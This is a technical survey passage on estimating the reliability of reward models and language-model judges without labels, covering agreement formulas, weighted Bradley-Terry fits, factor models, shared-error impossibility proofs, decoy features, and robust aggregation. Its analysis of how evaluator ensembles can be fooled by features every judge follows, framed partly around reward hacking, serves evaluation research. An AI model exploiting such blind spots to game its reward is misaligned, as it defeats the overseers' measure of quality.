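Take two responses to the same prompt, one of them better, and toss a fair coin to decide which to call the first. Let $t$ be +1 if the better response came first before the toss and −1 otherwise, and let $u_i$ be reward model $i$'s vote in that original order. Let $c$ be −1 if the coin swaps the responses and +1 if it does not. After the toss, the truth is $y=ct$ and the vote is $v_i=cu_i$. The vote is correct when the following product is +1:

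$$e_i=v_iy=c^2u_it=u_it$$

The coin has dropped out, so whether the reward model is right depends only on the pair. (This step requires the model to score each response separately, so that swapping them merely reverses its vote.) The coin is fair and independent of the pair, so $y$ is +1 half the time whatever the pair contains, and $y$ is independent of $e_i$. Therefore

$$P(v_i=1\mid y=1)=P(e_i=1)=P(v_i=-1\mid y=-1)$$

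One accuracy per reward model is therefore enough, and the formula needs no correction for class imbalance.

Shuffling does not make the reward models' errors conditionally independent, however. Every reward model has trouble ranking two responses of nearly equal quality, so errors concentrate on the close pairs. In some pairs, neither response is better. If 20% of the answers to a mathematics question are right, only 32% of random pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. On the other pairs, the votes must reflect something other than correctness, perhaps style, and any agreement about style raises the estimated accuracies. The user can drop pairs with the same final answer, but this leaves pairs with two different wrong answers.

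A language-model judge that reads both responses in one prompt may favour whichever comes first. Shuffling the order keeps the prior probability that the first response is better at one half, but such a judge is still right more often when the better response comes first. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes this preference by running the judge in both orders and averaging the results. If a judge gives a response a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the averaged probability is 75%.

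### Items compared many times

When several judges compare the same items repeatedly, a user can estimate how far apart the items are, and a mistake on a close pair then counts less against a judge. Two methods from 2026 do this by adding a reliability parameter to the Bradley-Terry model. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, write the probability that judge $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ as

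$$P_k(i\succ j)=\sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the item's hidden strength and $\gamma_k$ is the judge's discrimination. If one item is a point stronger than another, a judge with $\gamma_k=3$ prefers the stronger one 95% of the time and a judge with $\gamma_k=0.1$ only 52% of the time.

Qian and colleagues' method, BT-σ, divides by a number $\sigma_k$ instead of multiplying by $\gamma_k$, so a small $\sigma_k$ means a sharp judge. It also uses the probability $p^{(k)}_{ij}$ that the judge assigns to each preference, not just the direction. The method chooses the strengths and the $\sigma_k$ to maximize the log-likelihood

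$$\sum_k\sum_{(i,j)}\left[p^{(k)}_{ij}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\sigma_k}\right)+\big(1-p^{(k)}_{ij}\big)\log\left(1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\sigma_k}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is a number for each judge, while $\sigma(\cdot)$ is still the logistic function. If every $\sigma_k$ is 1, the best-fitting strengths depend only on the judges' average probability for each pair, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to all the judges already averages them with equal weight. With separate values, the fit weights the mismatch between each judge's probabilities and the fitted ones in proportion to $1/\sigma_k$.

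Xu and colleagues prove that the preference probabilities determine their model up to a shift and a scale. Suppose $(s,\gamma)$ and $(\tilde s,\tilde\gamma)$ give the same probability for every pair and judge, and not all items are equally strong. Then, for some $a\neq0$ and some $b$,

$$\tilde s_i=as_i+b,\qquad \tilde\gamma_k=\gamma_k/a$$

Judge $k$'s log-odds for a pair are $\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)$, the judge's discrimination times the gap in strength between the two items. Dividing one judge's log-odds by another's on the same pair cancels the gap and leaves the ratio of their discriminations. Dividing one judge's log-odds on two pairs leaves the ratio of the gaps. Xu and colleagues fix the remaining scale, sign and offset by requiring the strengths to sum to zero and the $\gamma_k$ to be positive and multiply to one. The same normalization works for BT-σ if $\gamma_k=1/\sigma_k$.

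The positive sign is an assumption from outside the data, like the earlier assumption that most verifiers beat chance. If nearly all the judges preferred the worse item, the model would fit a reversed ranking and give them high discriminations. The theorem needs only two judges, whereas yes-or-no votes needed three, because the model assumes that every judge's preferences follow one common ranking, which it treats as the truth. Xu and colleagues therefore warn against reading $\gamma_k$ as a measure of objective correctness.

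### How much the reliability parameter helps

Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ on three datasets, with eight small open-weight language models as judges. SummEval contains 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, Topical-Chat has 60 conversations with six candidate replies each, and NovelEval has questions with passages to rank by relevance. People had rated all the summaries, replies and passages. The table gives the average rank correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

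| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | NovelEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 45.15 | 54.64 | 43.59 |
| Bradley-Terry, equal weights | 49.40 | 58.50 | 45.28 |
| BT-σ | 50.50 | 59.92 | 46.92 |
| Best single judge, best fitting method | 50.40 | 63.66 | 45.33 |

BT-σ beats the average win probability by 3.3 to 5.4 points, but on the first two data sets most of that gain comes from fitting a single ranking. The reliability parameter itself adds 1.1 to 1.6 points. The NovelEval result is weak evidence because it covers only seven of the 21 questions. Qian and colleagues dropped the other 14 because the judges' average preferences on them had almost no correlation with the human ratings, so choosing the questions required human ratings.

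The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, roughly matches the weighted ensemble on SummEval and clearly beats it on Topical-Chat. A user without labels would not know to pick it, but good weights should have brought the ensemble closer to its result. Ensemble size also matters, since on Topical-Chat the reliability parameter added 2.1 points with two judges and nothing with three.

Xu and colleagues rank whole language models, so their judges can compare the same two models on many prompts. They used 10,000 comparisons from each of three public data sets (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback) and collected another 36,000 themselves, with 45 models and 18 judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people had also voted, the rank correlation with the human ranking of 20 models was 0.9955 with estimated weights and 0.9699 with equal weights. Three swaps between neighbouring models would give the higher figure.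 Estimated weights also moved GPT-4 from third place to first.

In another test, with six weaker judges and two stronger ones, estimated weights raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. This comparison is biased towards the weighted method, because the reference ranking came from fitting that same method to the full data. The two judges that the team had chosen in advance as strong received the highest discriminations, 3.5 and 2.9, while one of the others received 0.05. Both strong judges come from Moonshot AI, so they may also share preferences that have little to do with quality.

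Xu and colleagues also report more precise scores. The average confidence interval narrowed from 0.211 to 0.185 on their own data and from 0.278 to 0.264 on Chatbot Arena. But the scale of the scores is arbitrary, and the weighted scores are less spread out. As a share of the distance between the top and bottom models, the weighted intervals are about 6% wider on their own data and 40% wider on Chatbot Arena. The simulations are better evidence for the method. When judges differed in discrimination, its 95% intervals contained the true strengths about 95% of the time. The equal-weight intervals missed the true strengths more often as data accumulated, because they narrowed around biased estimates.

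### Whether consistency is evidence of truth

A judge contradicts itself if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Qian and colleagues found that $1/\sigma_k$ correlates with how rarely a judge produces such cycles, at 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat. It correlated less strongly with how well the judges agreed with people, at 0.72 and 0.67. With eight judges, a standard 95% interval around 0.72 runs from about 0.03 to 0.95.

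If the responses have a true order, at least one of the three preferences in every cycle is wrong. A judge that has compared every pair therefore has an error rate of at least a third of the share of triples that form cycles. Cycles don't give an upper limit on the error rate, because a judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, however often it is wrong.

A single judge that prefers longer responses would probably get a low weight in a varied ensemble, because its preferences would not fit the common ranking. If most of the judges preferred longer responses, the common ranking would partly reflect length, and the judges with the strongest length bias could get the highest weights. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without ground truth, no method can tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority. Consistency therefore helps find careless judges,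 but it is poor evidence that the remaining ones are right.

Consistency cannot distinguish good reward models from bad ones, because a reward model gives each response a single score, and preferences derived from those scores cannot form a cycle. Converting the scores to probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula also makes the estimates depend on scale. If two reward models rank responses identically but one spreads its scores twice as widely, BT-σ gives that one twice the $1/\sigma_k$. Using only the direction of each preference removes this effect, but if a reward model agrees with the fitted ranking on every pair, a larger $\gamma_k$ always fits better, and the estimate grows without limit. Anyone applying these methods to reward models would need to put the scores on a common scale or restrict the parameters.

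### One factor behind the scores

A user can also skip comparisons and model the scores directly. The simplest version, which psychologists have long used to infer ability from several test results, has one hidden factor:

$$x_k=\lambda_kq+e_k$$

Here $x_k$ is reward model $k$'s score for a response, minus its average score for the prompt, since each prompt can have its own arbitrary constant. The response's quality relative to others for that prompt is $q$, the loading $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the score responds to quality, and $e_k$ is the error. Quality has no natural unit, so set its variance to 1. If the errors are uncorrelated with quality and with each other, then

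$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,x_k)=\lambda_j\lambda_k,\qquad \lambda_1^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_3)}{\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,x_3)}$$

The algebra is the same as for votes. Three reward models have three pairwise covariances, which are enough to determine their three loadings as long as none is zero. The overall sign again has to come from outside information. The errors only have to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence.

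If each model's scores are rescaled to variance 1, its loading equals its correlation with quality. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would give the models' scores pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, and the formula gives the first model's squared loading as $0.72\times0.45/0.40=0.81=0.9^2$. The best linear combination weights each score by its loading divided by its error variance, here 4.7, 2.2 and 0.7. Its correlation with quality is 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the best model alone and 0.89 for the equal-weight average.

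Loadings absorb differences in scale that would spoil a simpler model. Dror, Nadler and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Regression*, studied experts who all predict a quantity in known units, such as the concentration of a protein. They treat each prediction as the best possible prediction plus a deviation, and assume that different experts' deviations are uncorrelated. The covariances are then sums:

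$$C_{ij}=g_2+a_i+a_j$$

Here $g_2$ is the variance of the best possible prediction, and $a_i$ is the covariance between expert $i$'s deviation and the truth. If $g_2$ is known, three experts give enough equations to find the three $a_i$. Usually $g_2$ is unknown, and any value from zero to the variance of the truth fits the covariances equally well, so Dror and colleagues need a further criterion to choose one. They also need the mean and variance of the truth, because predictions alone do not determine its units. This version suits reward models poorly, because two models that ranked responses perfectly but doubled the scale of quality would have strongly correlated deviations.

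### Turning scores into votes

Weaver and FUSE convert scores into yes-or-no votes, which discards how far each score lies from the threshold. If scores and quality are normally distributed and the threshold is the median, a vote's correlation with quality is about 80% of the score's.

Thresholding can also make errors dependent even if they were uncorrelated in the scores. Suppose "right" means above-median quality. Every reward model can easily reject a response just above the median by mistake, so the models tend to be wrong about the same borderline responses. For the three models above, with normal scores, the agreement formula gives accuracies of 88%, 84% and 70%, but the true values are 86%, 80% and 67%. The same problem occurs with pairs seen once, because the models tend to misjudge the same close pairs. The formula still ranks the models correctly, but it overestimates the accuracy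 of each.

Votes also have advantages over raw scores. Stretching the scores or making some of them extreme doesn't change the votes, as long as each score stays on the same side of the threshold. With raw scores, the one-factor model assumes that scores rise linearly with quality, and a few extreme scores can dominate a covariance. Votes also suit a truth that is itself yes-or-no, and their third moment can reveal the share of correct responses. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE* that third moments contain no information when scores and factors are jointly normal.

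In Qian and colleagues' results on Topical-Chat, the judge Mistral-7B reached a rank correlation of 48 when the fit used only the direction of its preferences and 40 when it used the probabilities. When all eight judges were pooled at equal weight, using the probabilities did better than using only the direction, by two points on SummEval and one on Topical-Chat. Keeping only the direction therefore seems most useful when the probabilities are very noisy and there are few other judges to average out the noise.

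A second factor that the models share, such as length, can bias reliability estimates from either votes or scores. Suppose three reward models each have a correlation of 0.6 with quality and 0.5 with length, and length is unrelated to quality. Every pair of scores then has a correlation of $0.36+0.25=0.61$, and the one-factor formula gives each model a loading of 0.78 instead of 0.6. The one-factor model fits these correlations exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

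Zhao and colleagues model the additional factors explicitly. They prove that the scores determine each factor's direction, but not its sign or which factor is quality, if the lists of loadings are perpendicular and certain other conditions hold. By default, they assume that quality causes the strongest shared variation among judges. If that assumption is doubtful, one of their alternatives is to use a small set of responses rated by people.

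## The view that shared errors cannot be seen from inside the ensemble

Critics of these methods accept the mathematics but doubt that reward models err independently. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) lists causes of agreement that don't indicate correctness, such as exposure to the same leaked benchmark questions or a shared training process. The critics argue that no algorithm can use scores alone to distinguish a shared mistake from agreement on the truth, because both can produce the same scores.

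### A change that leaves every score the same

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in a few lines. Suppose the user has put all the reward models on a common scale. For a given prompt, write model $k$'s score for response $a$ as

$$s_k(a)=q(a)+b_k+e_k(a)$$

Here $q(a)$ is the response's true quality, $b_k$ is a constant offset for that model on that prompt, and $e_k(a)$ is the model's error, which averages zero over the responses. Now take any function $h(a)$ that also averages zero, add it to quality and subtract it from every model's error:

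$$\big(q(a)+h(a)\big)+b_k+\big(e_k(a)-h(a)\big)=s_k(a)$$

Every score stays the same, so everything a user could calculate from the scores also stays the same, including averages, correlations, agreement rates and the fit of any statistical model. Adding more responses does not help, because the scores for each response are unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that every reward model gives long responses a bonus. The scores fit two explanations equally well: the models share an error, or they are right because readers really prefer longer responses.

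Because $h$ can be almost anything, the accounts can differ enormously. If $h$ equals the models' average error, the ensemble average becomes a perfect measure of quality, apart from a constant. If $h$ cancels all the variation in $q$, every response is equally good and the scores reflect only error. Doubling that $h$ reverses the true order of the responses. The sign problem in the three-verifier formula was much milder because one outside belief, that most verifiers beat chance, settled it, whereas here the user would need an outside belief about every response.

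The same argument works for votes. In the earlier derivation, a vote is $v_i=y\,e_i$, where $y$ is the truth and $e_i$ is +1 for a correct vote and −1 for a mistaken one. If "right" and "wrong" are swapped on any set of responses, and every correct vote there is turned into a mistake and every mistake into a correct vote, both factors change sign and the votes stay the same.

None of this contradicts the theorems about agreement, which assume independent errors. That assumption excludes most choices of $h$, because subtracting the same quantity from every model's error usually makes the errors correlated. The scores themselves don't exclude those choices, and they provide no support for the assumption.

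Bayesian methods have the same limit. If two explanations give the observed scores the same probability, the scores do not change their relative probabilities. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking label quality, tracks both the probability that a label is correct and the probability that the judges share a lasting bias. This is a reasonable way to represent the uncertainty, but further votes cannot resolve it if a correct label and a shared bias would produce the same votes.

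Medical statisticians faced this problem long before reward models existed. They often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no definitive one. In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, Sunkavalli (2026) credits them with showing by 2004 that estimates of the correlation between the tests' errors can depend on the choice of statistical model.

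### What disagreement measures

Split each model's error into a shared part $c$ and a part of its own, so that $e_k=c+u_k$. With bars for averages over the ensemble, a model's distance from the average score is

$$s_k-\bar s=(b_k-\bar b)+(u_k-\bar u)$$

Quality has dropped out, and so has the shared error. Disagreement, usually the average of these squared distances, therefore depends only on the offsets and the models' own errors. Suppose there are $J$ models with equal offsets, and that their own errors have equal variance and are independent of each other and of $c$. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected disagreement $D$ and the variance of the ensemble average's error are then

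$$E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Two imaginary ensembles of five models show how far apart these can be.

| | Variance of shared error | Variance of each model's own error | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Varied models | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

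The varied models disagree eight times as much, yet their average has less than half the error variance. A user who treated low disagreement as a sign of safety would choose the worse ensemble.

Disagreement can also overstate the errors that affect selection. If one model scores every response to a prompt too high by the same amount, this offset adds to the disagreement but can't change which response wins best-of-N selection. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt removes the offset. A shared error that varies from response to response can change the winner, but it doesn't show up in disagreement.

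Afrin and Shihab suggest that disagreement can still point to ambiguous prompts, to ranges where the scores are badly calibrated, and to responses where one more label would probably change the verdict. Filtering on disagreement is riskier, because a user who discards every response on which the models disagree may throw away cases that are merely hard and keep those that every model gets wrong.

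In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested models from two families on four sets of financial questions and compared the consistency of the answers with their accuracy on each example. Both families gave some answers that were consistent but wrong, and some of these errors remained even under the strictest threshold for consistency. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of items.

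### Two copies

The simplest shared error comes from including the same model twice. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and errs independently, while models B and C are right 70% of the time and always vote the same way. As in the simple formula, right and wrong responses are equally common and each model is equally accurate on both. A agrees with each copy 62% of the time, an average product of 0.24, and the copies' average product is 1. The three-verifier formula gives

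$$a_B^2=\frac{0.24\times1}{0.24}=1,\qquad a_A^2=\frac{0.24\times0.24}{1}=0.0576$$

The edges are 1 for each copy and 0.24 for A, so the estimated accuracies are 100% and 62%. The formula in effect treats the copies' votes as the truth, so A's estimated accuracy is just its rate of agreement with them. A vote weighted by these estimates follows the copies and is right 70% of the time, although A alone would be right 80% of the time. A plain majority vote also follows the copies, but it doesn't involve rating them as perfect.

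Two models that never disagree would be easy to notice, but a much smaller overlap is enough to make the ranking wrong. The formula ranks B and C above A once they agree with each other more often than with A, which here means more than 62% of the time. Two independent models with 70% accuracy would already agree 58% of the time.

The three models' votes do not reveal the mistake. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out that estimating the seven unknowns uses all the numbers the votes provide, leaving none for testing independence. Four raters would leave six numbers for that test, and five would leave 20.

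If we add a fourth model, D, which is 80% accurate and independent of the others, the formula estimates A's accuracy at 80% when it compares A with B and D, but at 62% when it compares A with B and C. Independence must fail somewhere, but we can't tell where from the votes. Two explanations fit them exactly. B and C could share their errors, or B and C could be perfect while A and D are each 62% accurate and share theirs.

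Knowing each model's true hit rates would not solve the whole problem either. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct an example with three judges, two of which usually vote alike. For one combination of votes in which those two disagree, the formula that assumes independent votes gives one label a 97% probability, even with the correct hit rates, when the true probability is 4%. They chose the numbers to make the point, and this combination would occur on only about one item in 400, but the example shows that a rule can give the wrong answer a probability near 100% even when it uses the correct hit rates for every judge.

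### A decoy that every model follows

Copies can be detected once there are enough other models. Shared errors are harder to detect when all the models respond to something that usually accompanies correctness. Suppose each model actually judges whether a response looks right, perhaps because it is fluent and confident. Appearance matches correctness for 75% of right responses and 75% of wrong ones. Each model judges this appearance correctly 90% of the time, and the models make their mistakes about it independently.

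A model votes correctly when it correctly reads an accurate appearance or misreads a misleading one, so its true accuracy is $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.70$. Any two models agree 82% of the time, so the average product of their votes, coded as ±1, is 0.64. From this, the formula estimates that each model has an edge of 0.8, and therefore an accuracy of 90%. Adding models widens the gap between estimated and true accuracy.

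| Number of models | Estimated accuracy of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 74.6% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 75.0% |

The vote converges on how the response looks, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. If five models all approve a response, the estimated chance that it is right is above 99.99%, but the true chance is about 75%.

Testing the fit of the Dawid-Skene model does not reveal shared errors. For responses that look alike, the votes are independent, so the model fits perfectly however many reward models and responses the user adds, but the latent truth it recovers is the decoy. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* warns that passing this kind of test does not establish independence.

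The estimates also penalize any model that avoids the shared error. When three of these models are joined by a fourth that ignores looks and is right 80% of the time, the fourth model's vote matches the looks only 65% of the time. The formula therefore estimates its accuracy at 65%, the lowest in the ensemble, and gives it too little weight to change any outcome. The ensemble is right 73.6% of the time, less often than the fourth model alone.

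Language-model judges share tendencies that people lack. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm did not explain the match. A decoy may therefore be hard to identify even after human ratings have shown that one exists.

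Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a related result about large panels. In their model, every judge beats chance, but the judges move together on right responses, usually towards approval and sometimes towards rejection. Under a rule that assumes independence, a mass rejection counts as decisive evidence that the response is wrong. If half the responses are right and the judges move towards rejection on a fifth of those, the rule's error rate approaches 10% as judges are added. With enough judges, a rule that accounted for how they move together would make almost no errors. No such rule exists for the decoy, because the votes contain no information about the truth beyond how the response looks.

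### The defenders' reply

Defenders of estimation can accept the proof and add assumptions. Afrin and Shihab's result allows this because it applies only to users who have neither an anchor nor any knowledge of how the errors are structured.

One possible assumption is that enough of the models err differently. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half the workers to make any errors at all, including perfectly coordinated ones, as long as the others err independently and each has a single accuracy across all tasks. Their algorithm's estimates of the workers' error rates converge on the true values. The coordinated group has to be a minority because, if half the models agreed with the true labels and the other half agreed equally often with a set of false labels, the votes could not be used to tell which set was true.

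*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) instead requires the number of honest annotators to exceed the square of the number of categories. The other annotators may coordinate with one another, but their errors must be independent of the honest group's. With yes-or-no votes, this means at least five honest annotators. A pool of 33 verifiers might contain that many, but an ensemble of five would meet the requirement only if every member were honest.

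Another assumption is that dependence is sparse, meaning only a few pairs of models share errors. Suppose the example with the two copies also had a fifth model, E, as accurate as A and D and with independent errors. One explanation is that B and C share their errors, which requires one dependent pair. The other is that B and C are perfect, in which case A, D and E must all share errors with each other, which requires three. Choosing the explanation with fewer dependent pairs now gives the right answer, which it could not do with four models. Zhao and colleagues build on a version of this idea, allowing direct links between a few judges as well as hidden factors that affect many.

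A sparsity assumption, which prefers the account where fewer pairs of models share errors, does not protect against the decoy. It favours the wrong account, in which looks are the truth, because no pair shares errors in that account and every pair does if looks are a decoy. Zhao and colleagues' default assumption that quality is the strongest factor the judges share also favours the wrong account, as does one of their alternatives, which prefers a factor that affects the competent judges about equally.

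### What the scores can still reveal

The impossibility result leaves open whether the reward models share large errors. The same scores could also come from an ensemble whose average is perfect, so telling the two cases apart requires evidence other than the scores.

Nor does it prevent a user from learning about errors that are not shared. Once the offsets are gone, the difference between two models' scores is exactly the difference between their errors, whatever the true quality. For five models, the scores determine how each model's error compares with the others' and leave only one number per response unknown, the common level. If the models' own errors are independent, three models are enough to measure each one's variance. With $V_{ij}$ for the variance of the difference between models $i$ and $j$,

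$$\mathrm{Var}(u_1)=\tfrac12\,(V_{12}+V_{13}-V_{23})$$

For example, if the three differences have variances of 0.5, 1.1 and 1.2, the models' own errors have variances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. A shared error affects none of these numbers. If it is the same for every model and unrelated to their own errors, it adds equally to each model's total error, so the ranking is correct even though the size of the total is unknown.

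The decoy example is similar when every model follows the decoy. Models that judge looks with 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy have true accuracies of 70%, 65% and 60%, so the estimates rank them correctly. The estimated weights are also the best available, because the most probable verdict on looks is also the most probable verdict on the truth. But the estimated confidence is wrong, and the weights fail once the ensemble includes a model that does not follow the decoy.

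A shared error that affects some models more than others can also leave evidence, because it makes some pairs of models more strongly correlated than a single factor would predict. Sunkavalli simulated a test for this, assuming that all judges respond equally to quality. The test detected a very uneven shared factor 91% of the time with 500 items, but detected a mildly uneven one only 11% of the time with 2,000 items at a 5% false-alarm rate. More responses should help, but an error that affects every model equally cannot be detected at any sample size.

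Reading the responses does not remove the limit by itself, because $h$ can depend on anything in the text. A user may find that all the scores rise with length and still not know whether length is part of quality. The user also needs some knowledge of quality that did not come from the scores. For instance, one of Zhao and colleagues' tests uses responses with a fake citation added. The citation cannot make a response better, so if every model scores the response higher with it, the increase is a shared error.

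## The case for equal weights, cautious rules or a few labels

Errors that the reward models share can't be detected from their scores alone, so a user may reasonably decide not to estimate weights from those scores. The simplest alternative is to give every model the same weight, perhaps with some protection against a few bad scores, and accept whatever shared error remains. A more expensive alternative is to pay for correct labels on a small sample of responses and use them to measure reliability directly.

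### Four rules that ignore reliability

Suppose $J$ reward models have scored a response on a common scale, and $s_k$ is model $k$'s score. Each of these rules turns the scores into one number:

- The equal-weight average is $\bar s=\frac1J\sum_k s_k$.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, $\min_k s_k$.
- The uncertainty-penalized rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, $\bar s-\lambda\,\frac1J\sum_k(s_k-\bar s)^2$.
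- The geometric median is the value with the smallest total distance to the scores, $\arg\min_z\sum_k\lVert z-s_k\rVert$. When each model gives a single number, this is the ordinary median.

The table applies them to four imaginary responses to one prompt. It uses $\lambda=0.5$, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues.

| Response | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance | Median |
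|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 5.0 | 3 | 1.80 | 4 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.00 | 4 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 4.6 | 3 | 4.28 | 5 |
| D | 6, 6, 6, 2, 1 | 4.2 | 1 | 1.72 | 6 |

Response A has the highest average, B the highest minimum, C the highest penalized score and D the highest median.

A has the highest average because of a single score of 10. Coste and colleagues point out that averaging does not stop a search from exploiting one faulty model, whereas the worst-case rule protects the user as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. But under the worst-case rule, a low score from any one model can rule out a good response, which may be what happened to D.

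The penalized rule is a compromise, but the user has to choose $\lambda$ and can't determine from the scores how large it should be. The penalty also depends on the units, because doubling every score doubles the average but quadruples the variance. Afrin and Shihab avoid this by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead. The worst-case rule is also sensitive to scale. If one model's scores run two points below the others', that model will usually set the minimum, and the ensemble will behave like that model alone.

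None of the four rules reduces a shared error. If every model overrates a response by $c$, all four results rise by $c$, because the variance stays the same.

Afrin and Shihab compared several rules on 120 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each problem. The average picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the worst-case and penalized rules each did so for 13. The test had little power to distinguish the rules, because the language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time and most problems had no correct answer among the 32. Cautious rules had a clearer advantage in Coste and colleagues' experiments, which optimized responses much harder.

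### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights ignore real differences between models, but estimated weights contain errors of their own. If the models' errors are independent with variances $v_k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to one, the weighted average has an error variance of $\sum_k w_k^2v_k$. The best weights $w_k^*$ are proportional to $1/v_k$. Any other weights add exactly

$$\sum_k v_k\,(w_k-w_k^*)^2$$

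to the error variance. This holds for equal weights and estimated weights alike, so estimating is worthwhile only if the estimates land closer to the best weights than $1/J$ does.

Suppose four of five models have an error variance of 1 and the fifth has 2. The best weights are 0.22 for each of the first four and 0.11 for the fifth, giving an error variance of 0.222. Equal weights give 0.240, only 8% worse. If the user's estimates of the first four weights are each off by 0.07, two too high and two too low, the error variance is 0.242, slightly worse than with equal weights. But if the fifth model's error variance is 9, equal weights give 0.52 and the best weights give 0.24, so even crude estimates would help.

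The spread in quality therefore matters more than the average. Li (2026) proves a similar result for votes in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*. When independent judges are all fairly close to chance, the advantage of ideal weights over a majority vote, measured by a standard bound on the error rate, grows in proportion to the variance of the judges' accuracies. With only three voters, weighting can change the outcome only if one model outweighs the other two combined, as the best verifier did in the earlier trio.

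More data reduces the noise in estimated weights but does not correct a false assumption. In the earlier example of three models that score how a response looks and a fourth that ignores looks, the estimated weights leave the fourth model no influence, and the ensemble is right 73.6% of the time. An equal vote, with ties settled by a coin toss, does better, at 75%, because it leaves the fourth model some influence.

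The sample can also be too small. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, notes that the evaluation sets used to check judges often hold a few hundred items or fewer, too few for Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a full error table for each judge. AGORA still weights the judges but fits fewer parameters, placing all items on one quality scale and giving each judge a sensitivity and a set of rating thresholds. Its advantage over Dawid and Skene's method grows as the evaluation set shrinks. Ahn also reports a statistic, computed without labels, that indicates in advance whether weighting will help. That would answer the objection about noise, but not the one about shared errors.

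### Protection against occasional nonsense

An equal-weight average is also vulnerable to failures that have little to do with a judge's usual reliability. A language-model judge may give everything full marks, or it may produce text that the scoring program cannot read and records as zeros. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proposes replacing the average with the geometric median to limit the damage.

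Their judges rate each response on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so a judge's score is a point in several dimensions. One of their examples has two attributes on a scale from 0 to 5, a true score of (2.5, 2.5) and a faulty judge that returns (0, 5). Suppose two sound judges return (2, 2) and (3, 3). The three ways of combining them give:

| Rule | Combined score | Distance from the truth |
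|---|---|---|
| Average | (1.67, 3.33) | 1.18 |
| Median of each attribute separately | (2, 3) | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | (2.21, 2.79) | 0.41 |

The geometric median can be computed by starting from the average, weighting each judge by one over its distance from the current estimate, taking the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeating until the estimate barely changes. The method uses unequal weights, but it recalculates them for each response and keeps no record of which judges are usually right.

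Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges, drawn from 13 open-weight language models with 4 to 675 billion parameters. They used 1,000 responses from HelpSteer 2, which people had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. They also used 100 responses from HelpSteer 3 and 1,000 from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the reference ratings. They then replaced 0 to 50% of the judges' scores with faulty ones.

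One test on HelpSteer 2 simulated faulty scores by setting each of their attributes at random to the top or bottom of the scale. With 30% of scores faulty, a panel of judges with 38 billion parameters in total had a root mean square error of 1.18 when its scores were combined with the geometric median and about 1.45 when they were averaged. A single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55, but this comparison favours the panel because a single judge has no other scores to offset its faulty ones.

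The gap was far larger when the faulty scores could be enormous. At 40% corruption on HelpSteer 2, the average's error reached about 4,951 and the geometric median's about 9.2. Both results are useless on a scale from 0 to 4, and checking that each score was within the scale would have caught the worst values. Acharya and colleagues also prove that even a small rate of corruption can bias the average without limit. However, their proof allows scores outside the scale. If scores must lie between 0 and 4 and 10% are faulty, the bias on any attribute cannot exceed 0.4.

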